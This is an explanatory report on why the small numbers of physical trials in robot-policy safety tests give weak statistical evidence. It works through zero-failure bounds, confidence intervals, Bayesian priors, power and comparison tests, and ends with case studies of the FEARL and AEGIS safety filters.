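# Small hardware trial counts and the statistical weakness of real-robot safety claims

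## How robots are tested for safety, and how few trials are run

A robot policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into movement. Engineers used to write these programs by hand. Many now train them on data instead, and nobody can tell by inspecting a learned policy how it will behave in a new room. Engineers therefore test whether the robot is safe largely by running it and watching what it does. Because physical robots are slow to run, published hardware tests commonly consist of ten to a few dozen runs per task, and safety claims often rest on no more than that.

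Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the learned policies that now get the most attention. They take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as an image encoder, a language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the motor commands. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, typically from a person steering the robot by remote control.

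A policy can also learn in simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of learned control for multi-fingered robot hands, finds that 54 of 113 papers use this method. The policy first learns by trial and error in thousands of simulated copies of the scene, using quantities that a camera cannot measure, such as contact forces and the object's exact position. In about half of these papers, a second policy then learns to copy the first but takes only camera images and joint positions as input. This second policy runs on the robot.

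Safety training fits easily into this scheme because simulated collisions cause no damage. Developers can subtract reward for excessive force, limit how often contact may happen, or end the simulated run on impact. According to Abuelsamen, DyDexHandover, a method for passing objects between two robot hands, restarts the run whenever an arm makes unintended contact with its surroundings or itself. The DyDexHandover paper reports no tests on a physical robot.

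Testing on a real robot matters because simulators only approximate friction, contact and camera images, so simulated results can be better or worse than real ones. Abuelsamen cites a case from *AutoEval* (2025), a project on automated robot testing, in which one policy completed a task in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and 47 of 50 attempts on the real arm. If task success can differ this much, researchers cannot assume that a safety record from simulation will hold on a real robot.

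### One trial, from reset to score

A trial is one physical run of a policy from a set starting condition to a scored outcome. Researchers also call it a rollout or an episode.

In *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that pairs simulated and real manipulation tasks, an operator puts the objects, supports and fixtures back by hand before each real run. The real scene follows the same written specification as the simulated one, but the exact positions differ. Hardware tests also often cover a narrower range of scenes than training did. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026), the simulator varies objects and physical parameters broadly, while on the real bench the rack, the card or the target cup stays in one place, depending on the task.

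The robot then receives an instruction and attempts the task. *Rho* (2026), for example, tests a VLA on three two-armed robots, one of which has to work a box fitted with buttons, switches, sliders, a knob and wires. It has 30 seconds to follow an instruction such as to flip the bottom switch with the left gripper. A person usually watches such runs with an emergency stop within reach. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, a trial ends at once if the operator stops the robot or takes over, or if a protective stop halts it. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark in which an arm moves objects from one bin to another, controls the operator more tightly. A scheduler picks the policy at random, the operator does not know which one is running, and the only permitted intervention is a safety stop.

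Somebody then scores the run. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a comparison of seven policies on twelve tabletop tasks, operators graded each run as successful, suboptimal or a failure. They used the middle grade for only 89 of 2,518 runs, so the scale was nearly binary in practice. All three grades concern the goal, and none records whether the arm hit anything on the way. However, Arkhangelskiy keeps a separate label for runs that ended in a safety stop.

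An operator who presses the stop button half a second before contact prevents the event the test was meant to detect, so nobody will know whether the arm would have swerved. The tester has to decide beforehand whether a stop counts as unsafe. Leaving stopped runs out of the count would most improve the apparent safety of the policies that operators had to stop most often.

### Why trials are few

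Every step of testing takes a person's time, and the amount depends heavily on the robot. At the low end, *ArmnetBench v0.1* had each operator watch three test stations at once, two with a single small arm and one with a pair. It gives a retrospective estimate of roughly ten seconds of active work per run, or about seven hours over 2,520 runs, in addition to the passive watching. By contrast, *OpenHLM* (2026), which trains humanoids to move about and handle objects, ran five trials per policy and task, explaining that the operator must return both the scene and the robot to the starting position each time. Abuelsamen cites an evaluation of one general-purpose policy against its baselines that took more than 2,500 runs and more than 100 hours of labour across three institutions, or roughly two and a half minutes of work per run.

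Hardware also wears down and heats up. During the *ArmnetBench* runs, an eye-drops carton and the velcro on the cable tasks deteriorated, which may have changed how hard those tasks were. The team also discarded two runs because an operator had reset the scene incorrectly. *AutoEval* ran one arm about 850 times in 24 hours, with regular pauses for cooling. Abuelsamen expects a tendon-driven hand to need several days for the same workload.

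Automation helps with some of this. The *AutoEval* system learns to reset its own scene and recognise success, and it needed human help about three times in 24 hours. *ScaleEvals* (2026) avoids resets by letting the robot play continuously among objects enclosed by acrylic barriers, though an operator still gets a message when an arm has a hardware fault. But these systems are recent exceptions. According to *From Rollout to Reset* (2026), which proposes another automatic reset system, a person still prepares the scene before every run in the benchmarks designed for reproducible starting conditions. Automation may also be of limited use for safety tests, which look for events such as damage to the robot or the scene. *AutoEval* lists such damage among the things that interrupt unattended testing.

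Li and colleagues stress that unsafe robot actions can do irreversible harm, which also limits how robots can be tested. Testers can't risk letting an arm strike a person to find out whether it would, or have it pour real bleach into a drinking glass two hundred times. They need harmless stand-ins, such as a blunt knife, coloured water in a bottle with a hazard label, or a padded dummy in place of a person. Each stand-in has to look enough like the real thing to the robot's cameras, someone has to set it up again after every run, and the result strictly applies only to the stand-in, not to the real hazard or person.

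Tests that involve a real person tend to be narrow. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset and evaluation for robots that work around people, ran 20 trials for each combination of task, model and condition. The same operator took part in every trial under familiar conditions, wearing the clothing colour most common in the training recordings for that task. This is a sensible way to isolate one behaviour, but it provides little evidence about people in general.

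### Violations, and what a clean record claims

A violation is an event that the test defines as unsafe, such as a collision, a force above a set limit, or the completion of a hazardous instruction. The violation rate is the probability that a trial drawn from the stated test conditions contains a violation, so it depends on both the policy and its surroundings. Small changes in the surroundings can have large effects. In Arkhangelskiy's benchmark, the policy GR00T had a completion rate of 57.8% when the external camera and the receiving bin were on the same side of the workspace and 35.6% when they were on opposite sides. These figures measure task success, but there is no reason to expect violation rates to vary less.

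Suppose a paper reports that a robot behaved safely in all 20 of its trials. Taken literally, this zero-failure result means that the testers observed no violation in those trials, which is true if the scoring was sound.

Readers often take a report of zero violations to mean that the violation rate is low. That claim covers future runs, so it needs an upper confidence bound, the highest rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence. A small number of trials can easily miss violations. A policy that commits a violation in one trial out of fifty has about a two in three chance of completing twenty independent trials without one.

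The most ambitious reading is that safe behaviour learned in simulation persists, to a stated degree, on the physical robot. A low rate of unsafe behaviour on hardware would not establish this by itself. The rate has to be compared with the one in simulation, and the safe behaviour has to come from the training, not from an operator who intervenes quickly or a robot that cannot do the task. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, seven policies made 210 attempts to push a cable into a holder without one clean success. If the instruction had been hazardous, the same record would have looked like excellent safety.

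### The published counts

A 2026 survey by Arkhangelskiy tabulates 13 VLA papers from 2023 to 2025, which typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition (one policy on one task). None of the 13 reports confidence intervals or a paired statistical test. OpenVLA and π0, two widely used VLAs, had about ten real trials per task. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 had 15, from five objects with three attempts each. Google's RT-2 had about 6,000 trials overall but only 10 to 15 per task. The survey's table also includes one recent counter-example from the Toyota Research Institute, with 50 real trials per condition and a full statistical analysis.

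The table is useful, but its 13 papers are a weak sample. Arkhangelskiy states no rule for choosing them, and many of the trial counts are approximate or given only as "tens". The heading "VLA" also doesn't fit every entry, since the list includes ACT, which *ArmnetBench v0.1* classes as a specialist imitation policy. The table appears in the appendix of a paper that proposes a replacement for current practice, so Arkhangelskiy had some reason to pick papers that illustrate the problem.

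Abuelsamen's survey is larger and much more open about its method. It covers 113 papers, 89 of which ran a real robot. Of those 89, 70 state how many real trials their results are based on and 19 do not. Measuring the 70 against all 113 papers would make the field look worse than it is, because the other 24 had no real trials to report.

Of the 70 papers that state a trial count, 39 give it per cell, meaning the number of trials behind a single reported rate. The most common per-cell count is 10 (16 papers), and the median is 15. Another 24 papers give only a total over all tasks and conditions, ranging from 12 to 750, and the basis for the remaining 7 is unclear. Abuelsamen is right not to pool these counts, because a total of 240 trials in one paper and 20 trials per cell in another can describe experiments of about the same size, and only the per-cell count determines how uncertain a reported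 rate is. About two thirds of papers from 2025 onward state a count, compared with about three fifths of earlier ones. The counts have not grown, and the yearly median has been near 20 since 2024.

To select papers, Abuelsamen assembled six topic bibliographies around well-known works and extended them by searching for papers up to September 2026. The search favours recent, English-language preprints, and Abuelsamen acknowledges that it missed at least one highly relevant paper. A language model helped to extract the data, and when the extraction missed a stated trial count, the paper was recorded as if it gave none. A later check of 34 papers that seemed to give none recovered 15 counts, which raised the total from 55 to 70, and the true total may be higher. The survey covers only multi-fingered hands, so its figures may not hold for grippers, vehicles or legged robots.

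Other estimates are similar. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) reports that comparisons of manipulation policies usually use 20 to 30 real trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 60. Recent studies still run few real trials. *RESET* (2026) trains robot programs in simulation before running them on four real robots. It tested its methods on 50 simulated layouts per task and then on 10 physical trials. *NoTVLA* (2025) used 20 real trials per task and method, reported no intervals, and says it treats these results as "deployment sanity checks".

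| Work | What ran on hardware | Physical trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenHLM* | Humanoid moving and handling objects | 5 |
| *RESET* | Programs practised in simulation | 10 |
| *HABIT* | Tasks with a person taking part | 20 |
| *NoTVLA* | Five manipulation tasks | 20 |
| *Rho* | Three two-armed robots | 10 on one robot, 30 on the others |
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | Seven policies on low-cost arms | 30 (29 in two cases) |
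| Arkhangelskiy | Four policies moving objects between bins | 26 to 46 |

Nearly all of these are counts of attempts at ordinary tasks, and neither survey was designed to count safety trials. The counts matter for safety because safety figures commonly come from the same small sets of trials, as a by-product of measuring success. In the main results table of Arkhangelskiy's own benchmark, for example, the operator triggered a safety stop in 18.6% of runs for SmolVLA, the weakest of the four policies, and in 2.0% for ACT. An appendix gives the two rates as 12.2% and zero. ACT had 151 runs, so the rate in the main table means three safety stops, while the rate in the appendix would be a zero-failure result.

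## What a few dozen trials can show about a rare violation

A test with no violations is evidence of safety only if an unsafe policy would probably have failed it. That probability depends on the policy's violation rate and the number of trials.

If a policy commits a violation with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, it completes n trials without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. A policy with a 10% violation rate therefore completes 20 trials without one with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.

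Testers can use this formula after a test, to find which violation rates the result makes implausible, or before one, to find how often an unsafe policy would pass. Both uses assume that every trial has the same violation rate and that no trial affects another. Real robot trials often break these assumptions, which usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the calculated uncertainty.

### The bound after a clean test

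Suppose a kitchen robot completes 20 trials without a violation. Its true violation rate could still be 1%, 5% or 10%, but it is unlikely to be 40%, because a robot with that rate would almost never complete 20 clean trials. Researchers usually rule out any rate that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. For a violation rate p, the chance of 20 clean trials is (1 − p)^20, which equals 0.05 when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. This is the 95% upper confidence bound, and for n clean trials it is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

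Taking logarithms gives a simpler version. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

At 15 trials, the median count behind a single reported rate in Abuelsamen's survey of robot hands, the bound is 18.1%.

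The rule comes from medicine, where small studies without a bad outcome are common. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, the rule's origin is unknown, but it appeared in the medical literature by 1975. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made it widely known in 1983 with their paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

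Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch and colleagues concluded that it was premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation the "method of choice" based on one series.

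To plan a test, one can rearrange the formula to find how many clean trials would bring the bound below a target rate p. The number is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. A bound below 5% takes 59 clean trials, one below 1% takes 299, and one below 0.1% takes 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the target requires about ten times as many trials, and a single violation during the test would leave the bound above the target. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a survey of trust in robots, therefore recommends supporting claims about very rare failures with engineering analysis and other evidence.

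The bound is an upper limit on the violation rate, not an estimate of it. A robot with ten clean trials has a higher bound than one with a hundred because its testers have less evidence, not because it is necessarily riskier. The drug-safety review describes a case where the bound is treated as an estimate. Regulatory guidance tells companies to use the rule of three when they assign a frequency to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make those side effects look more common than they are.

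The 95% confidence level is also a choice. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on early medical trials, recommends the general formula over the rule of three because it allows other confidence levels. For 20 trials without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 10.9% at 90% confidence and 20.6% at 99%.

The difference between one-sided and two-sided intervals also causes confusion. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end. After a clean test, the lower end is zero, so no error can occur there. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that the interval then actually has 97.5% confidence. For 20 clean trials, its upper end is 16.8%, compared with 13.9% for the one-sided bound. Both figures are correct, but bounds from different papers can't be compared unless each paper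 states which convention it uses.

Researchers also have to decide what bound is good enough. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, sets a tolerance of 20% in advance. In a control test of 20 components, its evaluator raised no false positives. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate and counts the result as a pass because that is below the tolerance. It says explicitly that it is not claiming the evaluator never raises false positives. This is good practice, but a 20% tolerance would be far too generous for most robots that work near people, and the same result would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

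This arithmetic assumes that the testers caught every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If a camera catches only half of all collisions, 20 trials without a recorded collision put an upper bound of 13.9% on the rate of recorded collisions and 27.8% on the rate of actual collisions.

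Combining several bounds causes the opposite problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism built into the rule of three compounds when probabilities are combined. Suppose a robot must pick up a knife and then hand it over, and testers ran each step 20 times without a violation. Taking the worst case of 13.9% for both steps gives a 25.9% chance of a violation during the job. But if the steps are independent, testers can pair the 40 trials into 20 clean runs of the whole job, which lowers the bound for the job to 13.9%.

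### Intervals when violations occur

Suppose the kitchen robot hit something in one of its 20 trials, an observed violation rate of 5%. The textbook 95% interval uses the normal approximation and extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. The standard error is the square root of r(1 − r)/n, where r is the observed rate and n is the number of trials. This gives an interval from −4.6% to 14.6%. A violation rate can't be negative, so the normal approximation is unsuitable here.

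The normal approximation fails when there are no violations. The observed rate is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval would mean that even a single trial without a violation proves the robot is perfectly safe. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robotics, warns that the approximation is unreliable for rates near 0 and 1 and recommends the Clopper-Pearson and Wilson intervals instead.

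The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound to results with violations. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the violation rate at which a result this good or better would have a 5% chance. For one violation in 20 trials, the limit is 21.6%, the rate at which the chance of zero or one violation is 5%. For two violations, it is 28.3%. Statisticians call the method exact because its error rate never exceeds the stated one. However, because violations come in whole numbers, the actual error rate is usually below 5%, and the interval is wider than it would be at exactly 5%.

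The Wilson interval keeps a nonzero width when no violations are observed, unlike the normal approximation, because it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate rather than the observed rate. It includes every candidate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate. After n clean trials, the upper end is 3.84/(n + 3.84), where 3.84 is the square of 1.96. For 20 clean trials it is 16.1%, and for one violation in 20 the interval runs from 0.9% to 23.6%.

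*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which uses language models to set up robot training, lists the Wilson interval for every possible result of a ten-trial test. Zero out of ten gives an interval of 0% to 28%, one gives 2% to 40%, and five gives 24% to 76%. With ten trials the interval depends only on the count, so readers could use the same table for other robotics papers that report ten trials.

The exact method is the better choice for safety claims. After 20 clean trials, Wilson's formula gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 11.9% on the violation rate, compared with 13.9% from the exact method. But a policy with a true rate of 12% would complete 20 clean trials 7.8% of the time, so Wilson's bound would be too low more often than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. The difference is small, but it makes the policy under test look safer.

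*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) derives bounds on a robot's success rate that are as tight as possible for a given number of trials. Gao and colleagues explain that the method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which smooths out the jumps between whole numbers and tightens the Clopper-Pearson bound. Because of this randomness, two teams with identical test records can publish different bounds, which seems a serious drawback for a safety claim that others will want to check.

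Exact bounds also allow a test plan that tolerates a few violations. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying policies trained by trial and error, accepts a policy only if the Clopper-Pearson upper bound lies below a chosen failure rate. For a limit of 5% at 95% confidence, a policy needs 59 trials without a violation, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. The larger plans take longer but are less likely to reject a good policy because of one unlucky run. Testers have to choose the plan beforehand. If they plan 59 trials, see a violation and then continue to 93, they give the policy a second chance to pass, which the calculation did not account for.

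### The Bayesian answer

A confidence bound describes how often the method would go wrong over many tests, not the probability that the robot is safe. Saying that the violation rate is below some value with 95% probability requires Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each rate was before the test.

The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the plausibility of each rate p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and 95% of the probability lies below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)). For 20 clean trials this is 13.3%, almost the same as the confidence bound, because the uniform prior has the same effect on the bound as one extra clean trial. The probability of a violation in the next trial is the average of the distribution, 1/(n + 2), or 4.5% after 20 clean trials.

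This agreement depends on the choice of prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that priors meant to express ignorance lead to very different answers when the count is zero. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. After 20 clean trials it gives a 95% limit of about 9.0%. Related priors can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero. These differences would hardly matter with dozens of violations in the data, but a clean test has none to reduce the prior's influence.

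Winkler and colleagues also object that the uniform prior is unrealistic. It gives even odds that the rate is above 50%, which few people would believe of a medical product or a robot being tested. They prefer a prior based on real knowledge. In their example, an existing X-ray contrast agent causes serious reactions in 15 of 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, but a prior centred on the old agent's rate lowers that bound to 0.11%.

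This is a fair argument when the new product closely resembles a well-studied old one. For a new robot policy, the estimate may depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose a developer believes before testing that the violation rate averages 1%, and gives that belief as much weight as 50 earlier trials. After 20 clean trials, the average falls to 0.7%. The developer can accurately report an expected rate below 1%, but very little of that estimate comes from the test, and a sceptic who does not share the prior has no reason to accept it.

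Winkler and colleagues also point out that a high estimate is not always a cautious one, which applies to robots whatever prior one prefers. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. At that rate, the chance that she had the disorder is 1.8%, because a high false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence. A more realistic estimate nearly triples the chance, to 5.3%. Similarly, if a robot's collision alarm has never gone off without cause, an engineer who assumes the highest false-alarm rate that the data allow could be too quick to ignore the first real alarm.

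### How often an unsafe policy passes

Before a test, the same formula gives the chance that a policy with a known violation rate will produce a clean record.

| True violation rate | 10 trials | 20 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 12.2% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 35.8% | 7.7% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 81.8% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 4.9% |
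| 0.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 74.1% |

If 100 laboratories each ran 20 trials of a policy that commits a violation in 5% of trials, about 36 of them could report that they saw no unsafe behaviour. If the violation rate were 1%, about 82 could.

The power of the test is the chance that it catches the problem by showing at least one violation, which is one minus the figure in the table. With 20 trials, the power is 64% if the violation rate is 5% and 18% if it is 1%. Reaching the 80% power that researchers commonly aim for takes 32 trials if the rate is 5%, 161 if it is 1% and 1,609 if it is 0.1%. So a test of a few dozen trials can find a policy that is often unsafe, but it will usually miss one that is unsafe once in a hundred runs.

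A violation also reveals much more than a clean test. Suppose an engineer thinks the violation rate is either 5% or 0.1%. Twenty clean trials are 2.7 times as likely under the lower rate, which is weak support for it. One violation in 20 trials is about 19 times as likely under the higher rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which analyses the safety tests that AI companies run before releasing a model, similarly concludes that for sufficiently rare harms one observed failure outweighs a clean record. It estimates that existing tests are too small by a factor of about a thousand to certify the rarest categories of harm. It argues that one should calculate which claims such tests can support, not that the tests are worthless.

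### Comparing two policies

Many papers make a comparative claim, for example that a new training method makes a robot safer than an old one. Suppose the old policy committed 3 violations in 20 trials and the new one committed none in 20. Fisher's exact test is the standard way to check whether chance could explain the difference.

The test takes the total of three violations as given and assumes the two policies are equally safe, so each of the 40 trials was equally likely to contain a violation. The chance that all three fall among the old policy's 20 trials is then 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38, or 11.5%. Having all three in the new policy's trials would be equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, 23%. The difference is not significant by the usual 5% standard. With 20 trials each and no violations by the new policy, the difference would be significant only if the old policy had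 at least five.

A Bayesian comparison of the same data sounds more favourable. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing robot policies, recommends starting from uniform priors and reporting the probability that one policy is really better than the other. Here, the probability that the new policy is more dangerous is 5.3%. The p-value is the chance of a split this extreme if the policies were equally safe, whereas the Bayesian figure assumes that they differ and gives the probability that the new one is worse. It does not show that the new policy is much safer, and it depends on a uniform prior, which looks doubtful for rare events.

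To plan a comparison, one needs the number of trials that would reliably reveal a real difference. For two violation rates p1 and p2, a standard approximation for each policy is

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)^2

where 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. Telling a rate of 5% from a rate of 1% takes about 280 trials per policy. Fisher's test is somewhat conservative, and the usual correction for this raises the number to about 330. Telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300.

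With the numbers of trials that robotics papers typically run, such comparisons are very unlikely to detect a real difference. If the true rates are 5% and 1%, Fisher's test finds a significant difference about 0.2% of the time with 20 trials per policy and about 2% of the time with 50. Abuelsamen quotes a warning from a team at the Toyota Research Institute that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". The warning is about robotics papers in general, most of which compare success rates. Gao and colleagues calculate that even distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 trials per policy.

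Trial counts recommended for measuring success rates don't apply directly to safety. Abuelsamen advises about 100 real trials for reporting a single rate, which keeps the margin of error to at most ten percentage points. Arkhangelskiy calculates that a five-point margin takes about 380. Both figures assume the worst case, a rate near 50%. Rare violations vary less from test to test, so 100 trials without a violation give an upper bound of 3% on the violation rate, which is much better than a ten-point margin suggests. However, a ten-point margin would be too wide to distinguish a violation rate of 5% from one of 1%.

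Matched trials, in which both policies face the same starting scenes, can help a little. The standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the scenes in which exactly one policy committed a violation. Gao and colleagues note that matching can improve efficiency when the same scenes tend to be difficult for both policies. When violations are rare, though, the policies' outcomes differ in very few scenes. Connor's sample-size formula, which Arkhangelskiy uses for success rates, gives about 190 matched pairs for telling a 5% violation rate from a 1% rate, even if the riskier policy commits a violation in every scene where the safer one does. That is about a third fewer trials than without matching, but still far more than a few dozen.

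Small comparisons rarely reach significance, and a non-significant result does not prove that two policies are equally safe. Suppose a policy commits one violation in 20 trials with its safety training and one in 20 without it. Fisher's test gives the highest possible p-value, 100%. Yet an interval built from the two Wilson intervals allows a true difference of up to 19 percentage points in either direction, so the results are compatible with safety training that prevents most violations or causes most of them. Gao and colleagues write that inconclusive differences "do not establish equivalence". To support a claim of equal safety, researchers need a different test, in which they state in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and then show that the true difference is smaller.

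### From one trial to a year of use

Even a violation rate of a few percent per trial can mean many violations a year if people use the robot often. A household robot that carries out 20 tasks a day completes 7,300 a year. If each task is like one trial, the expected number of violations in a year is 7,300 times the violation rate.

After 20 clean trials the upper bound is 13.9%, so the test is compatible with up to about 1,000 violations a year. That limit falls to about 215 after 100 clean trials, about 73 after 300 and about seven after 2,995. Testers would need about 21,900 clean trials to bring it below one expected violation a year. At two and a half minutes of labour per trial, a figure from one of the larger evaluations that Abuelsamen cites, this would take more than 900 hours, and any change to the policy could require a new test.

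These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. The robot with 20 clean trials may well cause no violations, and under the uniform prior from earlier, the expected number is about 330 a year. But the test gives a buyer almost no information about whether the robot will have an accident every day or never, because the results are consistent with both.

The calculation assumes that the violation rate stays the same throughout the year and that the home resembles the test. It does not assume that the household tasks are independent, because dependence would not change the expected total. Dependence could change how the violations are spread, so an average of one a month could mean twelve separate accidents over the year or twelve in one afternoon, all caused by a dirty camera.

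The estimate also depends on which tasks the testers gave the robot. If they ran ordinary tasks, 7,300 is the right number to multiply by. If every trial presented a deliberate hazard, such as an instruction to pour bleach into a glass, the right number is how many times a year that hazard comes up at home. If it comes up once a month, 20 clean trials allow for at most 1.7 expected violations a year from that hazard, but they provide no information about the robot's other 7,288 tasks.

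## Recent hardware safety experiments and what their counts support

Recent robot safety papers report hardware tests ranging from 18 trials per policy to 1,500. Some papers test a safety filter, a component that checks the action a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. Others train the policy itself to avoid collisions or refuse dangerous instructions. Most compare a robot with and without the safety method. Such a comparison can show that the method reduces violations and may also suggest that few remain, but when the unprotected robot is often unsafe, a reduction is much easier to establish than a low remaining rate.

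The papers give counts or percentages for their hardware tests. The p-values, bounds and intervals below are this report's own calculations, which apply the previous section's methods to those published figures and treat all trials as independent.

### A filter with no collisions in 18 trials

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a design that splits a robot's policy into two networks. A large network interprets the instruction and any camera images, then passes a short summary to a small network. The small network uses this summary and distance readings from a laser scanner to choose the action. It is small enough for verification software to determine in advance which inputs it handles safely. For the remaining inputs, a safety filter checks the proposed action against five fixed rules, one of which forbids driving forward if the scanner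 detects something within 20 cm straight ahead.

Corsi and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and ran it without further training on a Stretch 2, a wheeled indoor robot. The test area measured about 2.5 by 1.8 metres and had three goal regions marked on the floor. The robot had to drive to the region named in the instruction without hitting anything. With the filter, it reached the goal in 61.1% of 18 trials and never collided. Without the filter, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of trials.

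The paper does not separately state how many trials the robot ran without the filter, but the 27.8% collision rate matches 5 of 18, and no other total below 36 gives a percentage that rounds to it. The 61.1% success rate also matches 11 of 18. The comparison is therefore almost certainly 0 collisions in 18 trials with the filter against 5 in 18 without it.

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 4.5%, just under the usual 5% threshold. If the unfiltered robot had collided four times instead of five, the p-value would be 10%. If the filtered robot had collided once, it would be 18%. Corsi and colleagues do not say whether both versions started from the same 18 positions. If they did, the exact McNemar test would be more appropriate, and it gives a p-value of 6.3%.

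A component that stops a robot from driving into nearby objects should prevent collisions, and the data agree with that expectation, so this is no reason to conclude that the filter may be useless. But a 95% interval for the reduction runs from 4 to 51 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The equal success rates rule out that the filter prevented collisions simply by keeping the robot still.

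The result is much weaker as evidence of a low collision rate. After 18 trials without a collision, the upper bound on that rate is 15.3%, or roughly one collision in every six or seven trials. These trials, all run in one small room, justify the wording in the abstract, where Corsi and colleagues describe the hardware test as "suggesting" that their approach supports practical transfer from simulation. The wording is too strong in the list of contributions, which describes the same test as "demonstrating" that the policy and the filter transfer directly, and in the results section, which calls the safety mechanism "fully effective".

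The simulator penalised every collision during training, so the policy had learned to avoid some collisions even without the filter. Two similar policies, tested in simulation without the filter, collided in 1.3% and 2.7% of episodes. On the real robot, the unfiltered policy collided in 5 of 18 trials (27.8%, with a 95% interval of 9.7% to 53.5%). If its true collision rate were 2.7%, the chance of five or more collisions in 18 trials would be less than one in 10,000.

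This comparison is imperfect because the simulated policies had an overhead view of the arena and the hardware version did not, and the paper gives no simulated collision rate for the hardware version. However, the filter also intervened far more often on the real robot, in 7.8% of steps compared with 0.12% and 1.13% for the two simulated policies. Much of the learned caution seems to have been lost in the move to hardware, and the filter made up for it with hand-written rules. That is a good way to make a robot safer, but the added safety came from the rules rather than from transferred caution.

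The filter also depends on its sensor. If the scanner gets no valid reading in some direction, the software assumes the maximum distance of 3 metres, so it treats a surface that returns no signal as open floor. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees require properly calibrated sensors, but 18 trials in one room cannot show how often that condition would fail in an ordinary home.

### A filter tested without published counts

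Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add a safety filter called AEGIS to an existing VLA without retraining it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, first names the object most likely to get in the robot's way. Depth cameras then locate that object, and the software encloses it and the robot's hand in two ellipsoids. The distance between the ellipsoids is h. At every step, the filter chooses the action closest to the VLA's proposal that satisfies

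dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In the simulated tests, α(h) was 10h. The hand may therefore approach quickly when far from the obstacle, but it must slow down as the distance shrinks, and h never reaches zero. Engineers call this a control barrier function.

Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle as long as the ellipsoids enclose both. They then test AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes that they built by adding obstacles to existing manipulation tasks. AEGIS avoided all collisions in 77.9% of episodes when the hand could move but not rotate, and in 68.9% when it could do both. The original VLA did so in 18.7% and 17.1%. This is a large improvement, but 22.1% and 31.1% of the episodes with AEGIS still contained a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these mostly to errors in identifying and locating the obstacle. Other parts of the arm can also collide, because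 the filter covers only the hand.

The hardware test used a Franka Panda, a common research arm, on two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements. According to the paper, the original VLA hit the obstacles, while AEGIS found and avoided them. The paper gives no trial counts or collision rates for this test and refers readers to a video.

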